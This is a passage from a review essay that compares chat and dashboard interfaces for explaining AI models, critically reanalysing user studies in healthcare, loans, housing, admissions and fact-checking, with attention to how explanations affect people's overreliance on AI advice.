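3. It inserts the results into sentences that the researchers wrote in advance. In this example, the model predicts diabetes for 53.2% of the patients, rising to 69.9% with the higher BMI.

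If the user then asks which features matter most "for these people", another command retrieves the previous selection of patients.

For questions about why the model made a prediction, TalkToModel runs LIME with several settings, along with a version of SHAP, and uses the result that seems most faithful to the model. To measure this, it adds small random changes to the features that an explanation ranks highest and records how far the prediction moves:

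faithfulness = the sum, for k = 1 to K, of the average of |f(x) − f(x with noise in the top k features)|

Here x is the patient's data, f is the predicted probability, and K is half the number of features, rounded down. If the features named in an explanation really matter, disturbing them should change the prediction a lot.

This design keeps the language model from making up results, but the model can still mistranslate the question. Slack and colleagues tested the translation step with reworded questions on three datasets. Their best version produced exactly the right commands for 64% to 77% of questions, depending on the dataset, but for only 24% to 51% of those that needed a combination of commands absent from its training data. A wrong but valid translation gives the user an accurate answer to a different question. Such failures seem to have been rare in the user study, where Slack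 and colleagues counted only 6 unresolved messages out of more than 1,000.

### Finding answers about a model

In that study, 45 healthcare workers and 13 people with graduate-level training in machine learning answered questions about a diabetes model. Almost all the healthcare workers had little or no knowledge of machine learning. Each person answered five multiple-choice questions with TalkToModel and five similar ones with a popular open-source explanation dashboard, in random order. One question was whether glucose mattered more than age in the prediction for a particular patient. Participants could also choose "could not determine".

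The first two rows of the table are from the paper, and the third follows from them.

| | Healthcare workers: dashboard | Healthcare workers: TalkToModel | Machine-learning group: dashboard | Machine-learning group: TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Correct, out of those answered | 66.1% | 91.8% | 62.5% | 100% |
| Correct, out of all questions | 49% | 79% | 46% | 94% |

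TalkToModel was also about twice as fast, with a median of 76 seconds per question compared with 159. More than 80% of each group found it easier to use than the dashboard. Among healthcare workers, 73% said they would be more likely to use it in future, but only 7 of the 13 people in the machine-learning group agreed. One person in that group preferred to look at the data and reach their own conclusion rather than get an answer within seconds.

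Almost half the mistakes on the dashboard were on two questions about the most important features for an individual prediction. To answer them, users had to open the right tab, select the right patient and rank the features. Judging by the percentages, healthcare workers gave 57 wrong answers with the dashboard and 16 with TalkToModel. The two questions don't account for the whole difference, because without them the dashboard total would still be 30.

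This is strong evidence that a chat system can help people find answers about a model. It doesn't show that participants understood the model better, because they had the tool open while answering. Someone could correctly report that glucose ranks above age without knowing what the ranking means. The study also didn't ask participants to make decisions about patients, so it can't show whether TalkToModel would help a doctor spot a wrong diagnosis.

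The two tools had similar functions but not identical explanations, which leaves some doubt about how much of the advantage came from the chat format. A later comparison removed this difference.

### The same explanations in chat and dashboard form

In *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026) gave people the same heart-disease classifier and the same explanation methods (SHAP, counterfactuals and what-if queries) through two interfaces. One was the type of dashboard that Slack and colleagues had used, and the other was a chat system called the Explainability Assistant.

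The assistant works much like TalkToModel but uses a general-purpose language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, without special training. The language model chooses which of 20 functions to run, and the software shows the results in prewritten templates. The software never sends the results to the language model, so the company that runs the model doesn't receive patient data and the model can't misreport the results. In a test with 343 requests, Gemini responded correctly to 87%, either by choosing the right function and details or by correctly choosing none. It responded correctly to only 2 of 15 requests that conflicted with the earlier conversation.

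*Explainability Assistant* (2026) reports an earlier test of the system, in which three experts answered questions about a model of energy consumption. Each expert answered five questions with chat and five with a dashboard. They got 100% right with chat and 93% with the dashboard, a difference of one answer out of 15.

For the heart-disease study, Barbu and colleagues recruited ten people with healthcare backgrounds but excluded five because their questionnaires showed signs of AI-written answers or other dishonest participation. The remaining five included a radiotherapist, a final-year medical student and students of public health and physiotherapy. Each answered six questions with each interface, about different patients. The table shows the results for all but one question, which asked for a personal opinion.

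| Question | Chat | Dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the model (chat) or the dataset (dashboard) | 4 of 5 correct | 2 described it, 1 gave a fragment, 2 couldn't find it |
| What did the model predict for this patient? | 5 of 5 correct | 5 of 5 correct |
| Which feature contributed most to that prediction? | 4 of 5 named the patient's top feature | All 5 named the top feature for the model as a whole |
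| What happens if one feature changes? | 5 of 5 correct | 5 of 5 correct |
| What else would change the prediction? | 5 gave an answer | 4 gave an answer, 1 gave up |

The biggest difference was on the question about the most important feature. Barbu and colleagues suggest that dashboard users confused the explanation for one patient with the ranking for the whole model, because the dashboard shows them side by side. The chat system gave only the explanation for that patient.

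Two dashboard users may have been looking at the right chart and wondering whether its starting point counted as a feature. One was unsure whether to answer "thalassemia" or "average of population", and the other wrote "thal = 3.0" and suggested excluding the population average as a starting point. SHAP scores for one patient start from an average prediction, and 3.0 looks like that patient's own value. If that is what happened, these users did not confuse the two views, and the result may make the dashboard look worse than it was.

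The chat system caused a different misunderstanding. When asked to describe the model that made the heart-disease predictions, one participant named Gemini, which only interprets users' questions. A small decision tree makes the predictions, so someone who confuses the two might judge the predictions by Gemini's reputation.

Participants found the chat system clearer and easier to use, and felt they understood it better, with a median difference of two points on a five-point scale for each rating. The median participant rated the two interfaces equally for trust and likelihood of future use. The participant with the most clinical experience rated both interfaces the same on every measure.

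Five people are too few to show which interface is better. A sign test counts how many people did better with each one, and even if all five had done better with chat, the two-sided p-value would be 0.06, above the usual 0.05 threshold. A study this small also can't estimate precisely how common a problem is. One of the five participants mistook Gemini for the classifier, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 70%. But such a study can reveal problems that designers hadn't thought of, such as this one.

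### Why those interviewed wanted both

Three of the five participants also gave interviews of about 20 minutes, and all three recommended combining the two interfaces. One wanted a chat panel inside the dashboard, another wanted dashboard elements inside the chat, and the third saw both as legitimate and complementary.

In their reasons and written comments, participants described different strengths in the chat system and the dashboard. Chat was easier to start with and gave answers specific to the patient in question. The dashboard showed the overall and individual views together, with reference values and charts. The chat system sometimes replied with a ranked table when a participant wanted only the most important factor. Two of the three interviewees also missed having a record of their earlier questions, a feature they knew from ChatGPT and Claude. The third thought a dashboard suited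 a professional setting better because it shows the user's expertise.

This is useful advice for a designer, but nobody tested a combined tool, so it isn't evidence that one would work better. People who have just tried two tools may ask for the best parts of each. A combined screen could also bring back the clutter that made the dashboard hard to use.

*Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026), a somewhat larger study, found a similar division of opinion. Of its 20 participants, 12 rated a chatbot as more useful than a dashboard, 2 preferred the dashboard and 6 rated them equally. On confidence, 8 favoured the chatbot, 8 favoured the dashboard and 4 chose both.

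### Deciding with a chat interface

Gupta, Basu and colleagues (2022), in *To Trust or Not To Trust*, tested decisions directly, but the system did not explain its advice. They asked 240 people to find student housing in Delft, the Netherlands, using either a chatbot or an ordinary web form. Each person did two searches with a list of requirements, such as a maximum rent, that only one house met. After the participant entered the requirements, the system recommended a house. For half the participants, this was the right house if they had entered the requirements correctly, and for the other half it was always a wrong one. Participants could accept the recommendation or open the full list of houses and choose for themselves.

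The analysis covers 228 people, who made 456 choices.

| | Chat: right advice | Chat: wrong advice | Web form: right advice | Web form: wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust score (1–5) | 3.87 | 3.45 | 2.35 | 2.37 |
| Correct choices | 65% | 42% | 63% | 53% |
| Opened the full list | 38% | 65% | 72% | 86% |
| Average minutes | 3.5 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 5.3 |

People trusted a chatbot that was always wrong more than a web form that gave the right advice. The trust score partly reflects how pleasant the system was to use, because it averages an entire user experience questionnaire, including ease of use and interface quality. Six of its eight categories also make up the study's separate satisfaction score. This web form may also have been unusually unpopular, since its users rated it below the midpoint of the scale even when its advice was right.

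When the advice was wrong, people using the chat system chose the right house about 10 percentage points less often than people using the web form. Gupta and colleagues take this as a sign that greater trust made people less careful, but the difference could be due to chance. If all choices were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 3 points in favour of chat to 23 points in favour of the web form. The correct interval is probably wider, because each person made two choices.

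The difference may have arisen because more chat users accepted the recommendation without looking any further. A participant who got wrong advice could find the right house only by opening the full list, which chat users failed to do in 35% of cases and web users in 14%. Among those who did open it, about 65% of chat users' choices were correct, compared with 61% for web users, so the chat format doesn't seem to have made people worse at comparing houses.

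Chat users trusted the advice significantly less when it was wrong, while trust in the web form did not vary with the quality of its advice. When the advice was wrong, chat users also opened the list 27 percentage points more often, compared with 14 points for web users. By these measures, chat users were more sensitive to bad advice, but their initial trust was so high that they still checked it less often than web users did.

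## A dashboard, a scripted chat and a language model in one loan experiment

The housing chatbot that Gupta and colleagues tested gave advice without explaining it. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, most participants could ask about the advice they received, using a dashboard or one of three kinds of chat.

### One task and five groups

The analysis covers 306 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, using eleven details such as income, loan amount and credit history. Participants first decided alone, then saw the AI's recommendation. Four of the five groups could also explore explanations before making a final decision.

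The recommendations came from an XGBoost model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The researchers chose the ten applications so that seven recommendations were right and three were wrong. In a pilot, 20 people without AI help got about 60% right, so most people could have improved by following every recommendation.

| Group | People | What they could do after seeing the recommendation |
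|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61 | Keep or change their decision |
| Dashboard | 61 | Open any of five explanations through tabs |
| Scripted chat | 62 | Pick prepared questions with buttons and menus |
| Evaluative chat | 61 | Do the same, with prompts and comments about the features behind their own first decision |
| Language-model chat | 61 | Type any question, or use one of five suggested questions |

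All four interfaces used the same five explanation methods: SHAP scores, counterfactuals, partial dependence plots, what-if queries and the path through a decision tree, which is the series of yes-or-no questions that leads to a prediction. A single path can only approximate a model that combines many trees.

In the scripted chat, users chose to ask about the recommendation, a changed application or the general effect of one feature. They then picked a question, read the answer and returned to the start. In the language-model chat, GPT-4 decided which explanation method to run and, unlike the language model in TalkToModel, wrote the reply itself.

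He and colleagues predicted that the scripted chat would produce better understanding, higher trust and more appropriate reliance than the dashboard. They expected the evaluative chat to increase trust and appropriate reliance further.

### People accepted more advice, whether it was right or wrong

In the table below, RAIR shows how often people switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, and RSR shows how often they kept a right answer when the AI's advice was wrong.

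| Group | Accuracy | RAIR | RSR | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 22 |
| Dashboard | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 34 |
| Scripted chat | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 52 |
| Evaluative chat | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 45 |
| Language-model chat | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 62 |

An RSR of 0.11 means that people who were right at first kept their answer only about one time in nine after seeing wrong advice. Suppose a participant correctly judges an applicant creditworthy, and the AI then recommends rejection. The participant would usually reject the applicant after using the language-model chat, but would be more likely than not to keep the right decision if given no explanation.

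No group matched the 70% accuracy that people would have reached by always following the AI. Final decisions agreed with the AI 74% of the time without explanations and 85% to 89% of the time with them. Each group's agreement and accuracy together show how often it accepted right and wrong advice.

In the language-model group, for example, people accepted an average of 8.9 of the ten recommendations and rejected 1.1. Accepting all ten would have produced seven correct decisions, but they averaged 6.3, so they must have rejected about 0.9 correct recommendations and only 0.2 wrong ones. The same calculation for every group gives the following rates, although rounding in the published averages could shift the last column by about two points.

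| Group | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Discrimination (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 76% | 70% | 6 |
| Dashboard | 86% | 85% | 1 |
| Scripted chat | 90% | 87% | 3 |
| Evaluative chat | 85% | 85% | 0 |
| Language-model chat | 87% | 93% | −6 |

Without explanations, people were only slightly more likely to accept correct advice than wrong advice. None of the interfaces improved on this, and people using the language-model chat accepted wrong advice more often than correct advice. He and colleagues did not test these rates, so some of the differences in the last column may be due to chance.

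The rates also explain why accuracy changed so little. Compared with people who had no explanation, language-model users accepted about 0.8 more correct recommendations and 0.7 more wrong ones, so the gains and losses almost cancelled out. If the AI had been right only half the time and people had accepted correct and wrong advice at the same rates as in the experiment, accuracy would have been lower with the language-model chat (about 47%) than without explanations (about 53%).

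### Which differences were significant

Because they were testing four hypotheses, the researchers lowered their significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125. The results for the reliance measures and accuracy were as follows:

- **Accuracy** did not differ significantly between the five groups (p = 0.059). The scripted-chat group averaged 5 percentage points more than the group without explanations, but this was the largest of ten possible comparisons, so it is weak evidence of a benefit.
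- **Agreement with the AI** was significantly higher in all four explanation groups than in the group without explanations. The same was true of how often people switched to the AI's answer after initially disagreeing with it.
- **RAIR** had a p-value of 0.026, which misses the researchers' threshold. In the follow-up comparisons, only the scripted chat scored higher than no explanation.
- **RSR** was significantly lower in all four explanation groups than in the group without explanations. It was also significantly lower with the language-model chat than with the dashboard.

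The experiment is therefore good evidence that the language-model chat led to more overreliance than the dashboard did. The chat's RSR was 0.18 lower (approximate 95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.31). The evidence that free conversation was worse than scripted conversation is weaker, because the language-model chat did not differ significantly from either button-based chat.

The scripted chat and the dashboard did not differ significantly on any of these measures. Based on calculations from the published averages, the scripted chat could have lowered accuracy by up to about 2 percentage points or raised it by up to about 6, compared with the dashboard. Its effect on RSR is much less certain, and could be anything from a fall of 0.21 to a rise of 0.09.

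The RSR figures may also be too low. In the group without explanations, people switched in 35% of the cases where they had been wrong and the AI right, and in 43% of the cases where they had been right and the AI wrong. Their reported switching rate across all disagreements was only 31%, though an overall rate would normally fall between the other two. Averaging each person's score can cause this, as can giving an RSR of zero to people who never had a right first answer when the AI was wrong, which would count them as completely overreliant.

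He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) have published the data and code in *User Interaction Dataset associated with IUI 2025 paper*, so other researchers can check this. The acceptance rates in the second table do not depend on how the researchers handled such people, and they also show the most overreliance in the language-model group. But the gap is smaller, with that group accepting 93% of wrong advice and the dashboard group 85%.

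### The test of understanding

The researchers measured objective understanding by comparing the three features that participants named as most important to their own decision with the model's SHAP ranking. The top feature in the ranking was worth 11 points, the next 10, and so on down to 1. They combined the points with a formula called nDCG, which gives less weight to the second and third choices. In its usual form, it is

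score = (p₁ + 0.63p₂ + 0.5p₃) ÷ (11 + 0.63 × 10 + 0.5 × 9),

where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the points for the participant's first, second and third choices. Someone who names the model's top three features in order scores 1. Someone who names the first, second and fifth scores about 0.95, and a person choosing at random would average about 0.59.

The language-model group scored significantly lower than each of the other three explanation groups, even though its members opened the SHAP explanation more often than people in the scripted and evaluative chats did. They may have found the ranking harder to take in when it came with GPT-4's commentary.

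A low score may only mean that a participant disagreed with the model. Participants could get a high score by repeating the top of the SHAP chart, because they named their features again after seeing the explanations. The score also ignores direction, so a person who thinks a large loan counts in an applicant's favour can get full marks even if the model treats it as a risk. It doesn't test whether people can predict the model's output or recognize its mistakes.

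Across the explanation groups, people with higher scores agreed with the AI more often (a correlation of 0.47) and made more accurate decisions (0.33). But they also had lower RSRs (−0.30), so they were more likely to give up a right answer for a wrong one. These results would make sense if the score partly measures how far people had adopted the model's priorities.

People who felt the explanations had improved their understanding of the important features also had lower RSRs (−0.29) and were hardly more accurate (0.05). He and colleagues suggest that the interfaces created an illusion of explanatory depth.

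### The abstract and the tests disagree

He and colleagues found no significant difference in understanding or trust between conversation and the dashboard, although their abstract reports that conversation improved both. Self-rated understanding did not differ significantly between the dashboard, the scripted chat and the evaluative chat. People with any of these three interfaces found the AI more understandable and predictable than people without explanations did, but these ratings also did not differ significantly between the interfaces. They found no significant effect on ratings of the AI's reliability or on general trust in it.

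The abstract's claim seems to rest on slightly higher averages for the chats. Later in the paper, the researchers acknowledge that the conversational interface did not produce significantly better understanding, trust or appropriate reliance.

An earlier account of the experiment, the master's thesis *Interactive Model Explanations for Greater Intelligibility* (Aishwarya, 2023), is clearer on this point. It reports on 245 participants and finds no significant difference between the dashboard and conversation in understanding, trust or reliance. The doctoral thesis *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025) repeats the stronger claim.

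The researchers had also expected conversation to make people more engaged. On a five-point questionnaire, average engagement was 3.15 without explanations, 3.33 with the dashboard, 3.20 with the scripted chat and 3.44 with the language model. These differences were not significant, although sessions with the language model lasted almost twice as long as sessions with the dashboard. People probably spent some of the extra time waiting, because the system made an average of 13 calls to the language model for each application.

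### Limits of the language-model comparison

The researchers added the language-model chat to the experiment later. They had preregistered their hypotheses, or recorded them before collecting data, only for the other four groups. Those groups contained 245 people, the number in Aishwarya's thesis of July 2023. The researchers then recruited the language-model group separately, so they did not randomly assign participants to the language model or another interface. People who joined Prolific studies at different times may differ in ways that affect how much they rely on AI.

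The language-model group also saw a different mix of explanations. Its members used partial dependence plots an average of 3.6 times each, compared with 13.5 times in the scripted chat, and used SHAP scores, counterfactuals and what-if queries more. Those three concern the applicant on the screen, so they may be more persuasive than partial dependence plots, which show general patterns across applicants. The extra overreliance could therefore come from the mix of explanations, GPT-4's fluent wording or both.

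The 1,946 messages participants sent, about three per application, point to another possible cause. Roughly 40% used the suggested questions. Others greeted the system or asked for its opinion, such as whether it thought the applicant was creditworthy. If GPT-4 answered by repeating the recommendation, users may have mistaken the reply for a second opinion.

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models are far more capable. A newer model might describe the explanations more accurately or point out that a recommendation looks doubtful. It might also defend wrong advice more convincingly. The experiment can't show which of these effects would be stronger.

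### Limits of the experiment as a whole

The dashboard group showed more overreliance than the group without explanations. A printed SHAP chart might have had the same effect, but no group saw a static explanation.

Users of both the scripted chat and the dashboard had to view at least two types of explanation for each application, so the comparison between these interfaces was fair in this respect. The experiment shows what happens when people have to look at explanations every time, whereas a loan officer at work might open one only when a recommendation looked odd.

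Every participant saw the same three wrong recommendations. The AI recommended rejecting two creditworthy applicants and approving one who was not creditworthy. Its confidence was high for two of the three. Recruiting more people would make the averages for these cases more precise, but researchers would need to use more cases to learn whether people respond the same way to other kinds of mistake.

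The exclusions could also have affected the results. For the first four groups, the researchers recruited 352 people and excluded 107 who failed an attention check or left data incomplete. Some of the checks came after people had started using the explanations, so a longer or more tiring interface could have lost more of its least attentive users. The paper gives only the total number of exclusions, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

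Participants had little financial reason to examine the advice closely. They received £4 for a study the researchers expected to take 30 minutes, plus 5 pence for each correct decision. Someone who caught all three of the AI's mistakes would have earned 15 pence more than someone who accepted every recommendation. A loan officer who is held responsible for bad loans has much more reason to check the advice.

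### Why the evaluative chat did not help

The evaluative chat was based on an idea from *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), in which Miller argued that decision-support systems should not recommend an answer and then defend it. Instead, an "evaluative" system gives evidence for and against the options a person is considering and leaves the choice to them. A loan officer inclined to approve an application would see the evidence for and against approval, but no recommendation. Miller expected this to suit the way people make decisions, since they often narrow the options by intuition and then weigh the pros and cons of those that remain.

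He and colleagues adapted the idea by using the three features that participants had named after their first decision. If someone had named income, the chat offered to show how income generally affects the model's predictions. After displaying the SHAP scores, it commented on how the features the person had named figured in them. The researchers hoped that people would notice where their reasoning differed from the model's and think more critically about both.

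This version left out the central part of Miller's proposal, because participants still saw the AI's recommendation. The comments also compared people's reasons with the model's, not with independent evidence about the applicant. If a participant had relied on income and the model had not, the chat could show that difference but not whether income should have mattered. When the recommendation was wrong, the comparison could lead people to doubt a good reason for rejecting the recommendation.

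Participants in the scripted and evaluative chats also did not differ significantly in how often they used any of the five explanation methods. The evaluative group agreed with the AI slightly less often (85% compared with 89%) and had a lower RAIR, which He and colleagues interpret as a sign of underreliance. But the two groups did not differ significantly in trust or appropriate reliance, so chance could explain this pattern.

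Removing the recommendation may not be enough to make the approach work. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) asked people to estimate, from 20 personal details, how likely each of four individuals was to earn more than the median income. One group got no recommendation but could click two buttons to see the evidence for and against. This did not significantly improve their estimates, and participants engaged only superficially with the evidence, even though they could earn a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy.

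However, Kornowicz also describes an experiment by Le and colleagues in which evidence without a recommendation led to better decisions and took no more time. Participants classified house prices as low, medium or high from only six features and saw some of the evidence without asking for it. Either difference might have made the evidence easier to use.

The approach may also suit experts better than paid volunteers. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that the approach takes more mental effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation. The paper therefore recommends it for fields such as medicine and law, where decision-makers are accountable for the outcome and may have time to explore the options.

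## Language-model assistants in other decision experiments

In the loan experiment, He and colleagues found that people who used a language-model chat abandoned more of their own correct answers than people who used a dashboard. That result comes from one task with ten cases, so it needs to be replicated. Few experiments have compared a language-model assistant with a more fixed form of help, and only some measured what people did when the advice was wrong.

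### Drone alerts and a set of familiar figures

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to repeating the loan experiment. Its 57 participants, all with some experience of AI or machine learning, checked 20 alerts from a system that detects cyberattacks on drones. The system was right about 14 of them. One group saw only the system's verdict, another could open explanations in a dashboard, and the third could ask the language model Llama 3.1 about the same explanations.

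Many of the drone experiment's figures are identical to those from the loan experiment, so they may not independently confirm the loan result. In both experiments, RSR (right answers kept despite wrong advice) was 0.57 without explanations, 0.29 with the dashboard and 0.11 with the chat. The three RAIR averages also match to two decimal places, as do the rates of agreement with the AI in the group without explanations and the chat group. Only the accuracy of the two explanation groups clearly differs, at 74% for the dashboard and 71% for the chat in the drone experiment.

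The two experiments had different tasks, participants and numbers of cases, so chance can't plausibly explain the match. The drone paper neither cites the loan experiment nor comments on the similarity. Its test statistics are also too large for 57 people. For RSR, the published averages and standard deviations imply a statistic of roughly 10, but the paper reports 38. Unless someone can explain these figures, the drone experiment shouldn't count as independent evidence that chat increases overreliance.

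### Finding the faults in a bike-rental model

Kruschel and colleagues tested whether an assistant helps people learn where a model goes wrong. They recruited 42 people whose jobs involved decisions in areas such as marketing or operations. Participants predicted how many bikes a rental service would hire out in a given hour, based on the weather, the season and the time of day. They had help from a model, which the researchers had deliberately weakened by training it on only part of the data, so it had learned some implausible patterns, such as higher demand in strong winds.

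Both groups could see the model's predictions and charts of how each feature affected those predictions. One group could also ask questions of an assistant built on an OpenAI language model, while the other could open a set of written questions and answers. The researchers based this set on common questions from a pretest and on the topics they had designed the assistant to cover, which made it a strong baseline.

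Participants practised on sixteen cases with their form of assistance and got feedback on how accurate each prediction was. They then predicted new cases without either, and answered eight questions about how the model worked and eight about where it made large errors.

| Measure | Assistant | Fixed text | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding (share correct) | 0.50 | 0.47 | Guessing: 0.20 |
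| Finding errors (share correct) | 0.34 | 0.31 | Guessing: 0.17 |
| Average prediction error (rentals) | 100.7 | 97.9 | Model alone: 120.6 |

None of the differences between the groups was significant. Participants as a whole predicted rentals significantly better than the model, but the explanations may not be the reason. Feedback on sixteen cases might be enough to teach someone to adjust the model's predictions, and common sense about cycling in bad weather would also help.

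Kruschel and colleagues write that, because the observed effect was small, they would not expect a much larger sample to change the result substantially. This assumes that the observed effect is the true one. Understanding scores were about 0.15 standard deviations higher with the assistant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.45 lower to about 0.75 higher. The assistant could therefore have lowered test scores by 9 percentage points or raised them by 15. Its effect on the average prediction error could be anything from a reduction of about 10 rentals to an increase of about 15.

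Suppose the assistant improved understanding by 0.5 standard deviations, about as much as the question list did in Mindlin and colleagues' experiment. A study with 21 people per group would find a significant difference only about one time in three, because it can reliably detect only effects close to 0.9 or larger. The remark would be correct if the true effect were 0.15, since a larger sample would then confirm that the benefit was small. But the data can't establish that the effect is that small, and a larger sample could show a useful benefit or a harm.

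The researchers also report that participants made only modest use of the help available. They suggest that the task may have been too simple to prompt many questions, or that the charts already explained enough. Their planned study will vary the charts, the assistance and the feedback separately, and should show which of these improves people's predictions.

### Discussing disagreements about admissions

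The most favourable result for conversation comes from a system that challenges its users as well as answering them. In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024) asked 153 people to predict whether applicants would get into a graduate programme. The participants had all been admitted to a US graduate programme, but they were not admissions officers. Of these, 54 decided alone. Another 51 made a prediction, saw the AI's recommendation with a feature attribution, and then made a final decision.

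The remaining 48 used the deliberative system, which worked as follows:

1. Participants stated how much each attribute, such as the applicant's grades, raised or lowered the chance of admission.
2. The system showed the AI's own weights next to theirs and highlighted large disagreements.
3. Participants could discuss any attribute with GPT-3.5, which took its facts from the prediction model and the training data.
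4. Participants could revise their weights at any time, and the AI could revise its own in response to their arguments.

For the AI's revisions, the system used this formula:

new AI weight = [(1 − U) × AI's weight + S × user's weight] ÷ (1 − U + S)

Here U is the AI's uncertainty, from 0 to 1, and S is the system's rating of the strength of the user's argument. Suppose the AI estimates that an applicant's grades raise the chance of admission by 13 percentage points, while the user thinks they lower it by 5. If U is 0.4 and S is 0.6, the two views get equal weight, and the AI's estimate changes to a rise of 4 points. If the AI were less certain or the argument were rated stronger, the new estimate would be closer to the user's.

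Each person judged four applicants. The researchers chose cases that were hard for both people and the AI, and the AI was right about only two of the four. The table's rates of accepting advice are calculated from the published figures for overreliance and underreliance.

| | Fixed explanation | Deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 52.4% | 59.8% |
| Correct advice accepted | 71% | 68% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 65% | 47% |
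| Discrimination (percentage points) | 6 | 21 |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 51% | 23% |
| Trust in the AI (1–7) | 5.52 | 4.47 |
| Median time per decision | 33 seconds | 236 seconds |

This is the opposite of the loan result. People who talked with the system accepted much less wrong advice and almost as much correct advice. The 95% confidence interval for the fall in overreliance is about 5 to 31 percentage points. The gain in accuracy is less certain, with an interval of about 1 to 14 points. Ma and colleagues report it as significant, but a simple test on the published averages gives a p-value of about 0.03, which would not be significant after correcting for the comparison of three groups.

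Much of the benefit may come from people staying close to their own first estimates. The median participant in the deliberation group moved only 9% of the way from their first estimate to the AI's, compared with 54% in the group with the fixed explanation. Neither group differed significantly in accuracy from people who decided alone. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that deliberation protects people from poor AI advice than that it helps them use good advice.

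Ignoring the AI reduces accuracy little when the AI is right only half the time. If people kept accepting correct and wrong advice at the rates in the table, and the AI were right 70% of the time as in the loan experiment, deliberation's advantage in accuracy would shrink from about 7 percentage points to 3. The two groups would be equally accurate if the AI were right about 86% of the time, and above that the group given the fixed explanation would be more accurate. Ma and colleagues warn that their result may not hold when the AI performs well.

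It is also unclear how much the conversation contributed. The deliberation group had to state a view on every attribute before seeing the AI's, which could have affected their decisions even without a chat. They also spent seven times as long on each decision and had an AI that could concede a point. Comparing them with a group that stated its views and saw the disagreements, but had no chat, would show what the discussion added.

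The conversation logs contain some evidence of critical thinking. Because of biases in its training data, the model added 11 percentage points for applicants from the US and subtracted 4 for applicants from Asia. Fifteen of the 48 participants identified bias in the AI, and one asked why it treated an applicant's Asian origin as a negative. They were comparing the model's reasons with their own idea of a fair decision. But readers of the fixed explanation could also see how each feature had contributed, and since they had no conversation logs, we can't tell whether fewer of them noticed the bias.

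### Checking the news with an assistant

One group at the National University of Singapore ran two much larger experiments on fact-checking, and neither showed a clear advantage for the more interactive version.

Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026), in *Althea*, tested a system that retrieves evidence about news claims. In the exploratory version, people could examine the source's record, earlier fact-checks, evidence on specific questions, or the arguments for and against the claim. After each piece of evidence, the system asked them for a provisional judgement. The summary version gave people a suggested verdict with its supporting sources. A control group read unrelated news.

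| Group | People | Correct immediately | New claims correct after ten days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory version | 203 | 83.5% | 58.7% |
| Summary version | 218 | 84.0% | 60.8% |
| Unrelated news | 219 | 59.1% | 61.4% |

Both versions helped a great deal at first, and by almost the same amount. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 5 percentage points in favour of the summary to 4 points in favour of exploration. Ten days later, without the system, neither group judged new claims better than people who had only read unrelated news. The exploratory group worked with more of the evidence, averaging about 5.5 checks per claim compared with 2.6 for the summary group, but was no more accurate at either point.

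The comparison is not clean, because both versions ran in a chat window and people in the summary group could also exchange messages with the system. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the exploratory version gave a verdict. It describes this version as withholding one, but later attributes the lack of lasting benefit to a verdict that users received after reviewing the evidence. If both groups eventually received a verdict, one would expect their accuracy to be similar.

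Another 321 people checked claims themselves with ordinary web tools. They were less accurate than users of either version at first (73.2%) but much more accurate on new claims ten days later (77.1%). Churina and colleagues conclude that practice without AI assistance may teach people more. However, they recruited this group separately, and only 46% of it returned for the second test, compared with 67% to 75% of the others. Those who returned may have been unusually skilled or motivated.

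Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, studied genuine photographs with misleading captions. They randomly assigned people in the United States, India and Singapore to a chatbot, a written fact-check, a set of source links or no fact-check. The chatbot, which used Llama 3.1, asked questions about the image, the evidence and the source in five steps before giving its verdict. The four groups together had almost 4,300 people. The paper gives its sample as about 2,200, which seems to be the number in a comparison of two groups.

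The chatbot improved people's ratings of the claims by a statistically significant 0.097 standard deviations compared with no fact-check. The written fact-check improved them by 0.042, which was not significant. Jaidka and colleagues describe the chatbot's effect as the largest, but they did not test it against the written version. The published effect sizes imply a difference of about 0.055, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.03 to 0.14, so the chatbot was at best slightly better. The chatbot, the written fact-check and the links alone all made people less willing to share false claims, and the links worked about as well as the chatbot.

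The researchers call their accuracy measure "discernment" because it is meant to separate good judgement from a general tendency to believe or doubt. It does this only if true and false claims carry equal weight. The score averages over all the claims a person rated, so if most were false, people could improve their scores by becoming more sceptical of everything.

A week later, the chatbot group's scores had fallen by 0.10 points more than the control group's on a five-point scale (p = 0.09). Most of that fall is the loss of the group's initial gain of about 0.07 points, and the chatbot users ended up roughly level with people who had received no help, although the paper treats the fall as a sign that the chatbot may have done some harm. The written fact-check's small advantage hardly changed, but the difference between the two declines is not significant either, so there is little support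 for the claim that more interactive corrections fade faster.

Jaidka and colleagues also summarize an earlier experiment in which 894 people in the United States and India received political information from a chatbot or as a static list with the same content. The chatbot's users were more confident and felt they had learned more, but they were worse at telling true claims from false ones. The summary gives no effect sizes. The result resembles the mismatch between felt and actual understanding that He and colleagues suspected in the loan experiment.

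### The four comparisons together

The table covers the experiments with both a conversational arm and a more fixed one, except those with doubtful or missing figures. The number of people includes only these two arms.

| Experiment | Task | People | Conversational arm | Fixed arm | Conversational v. fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
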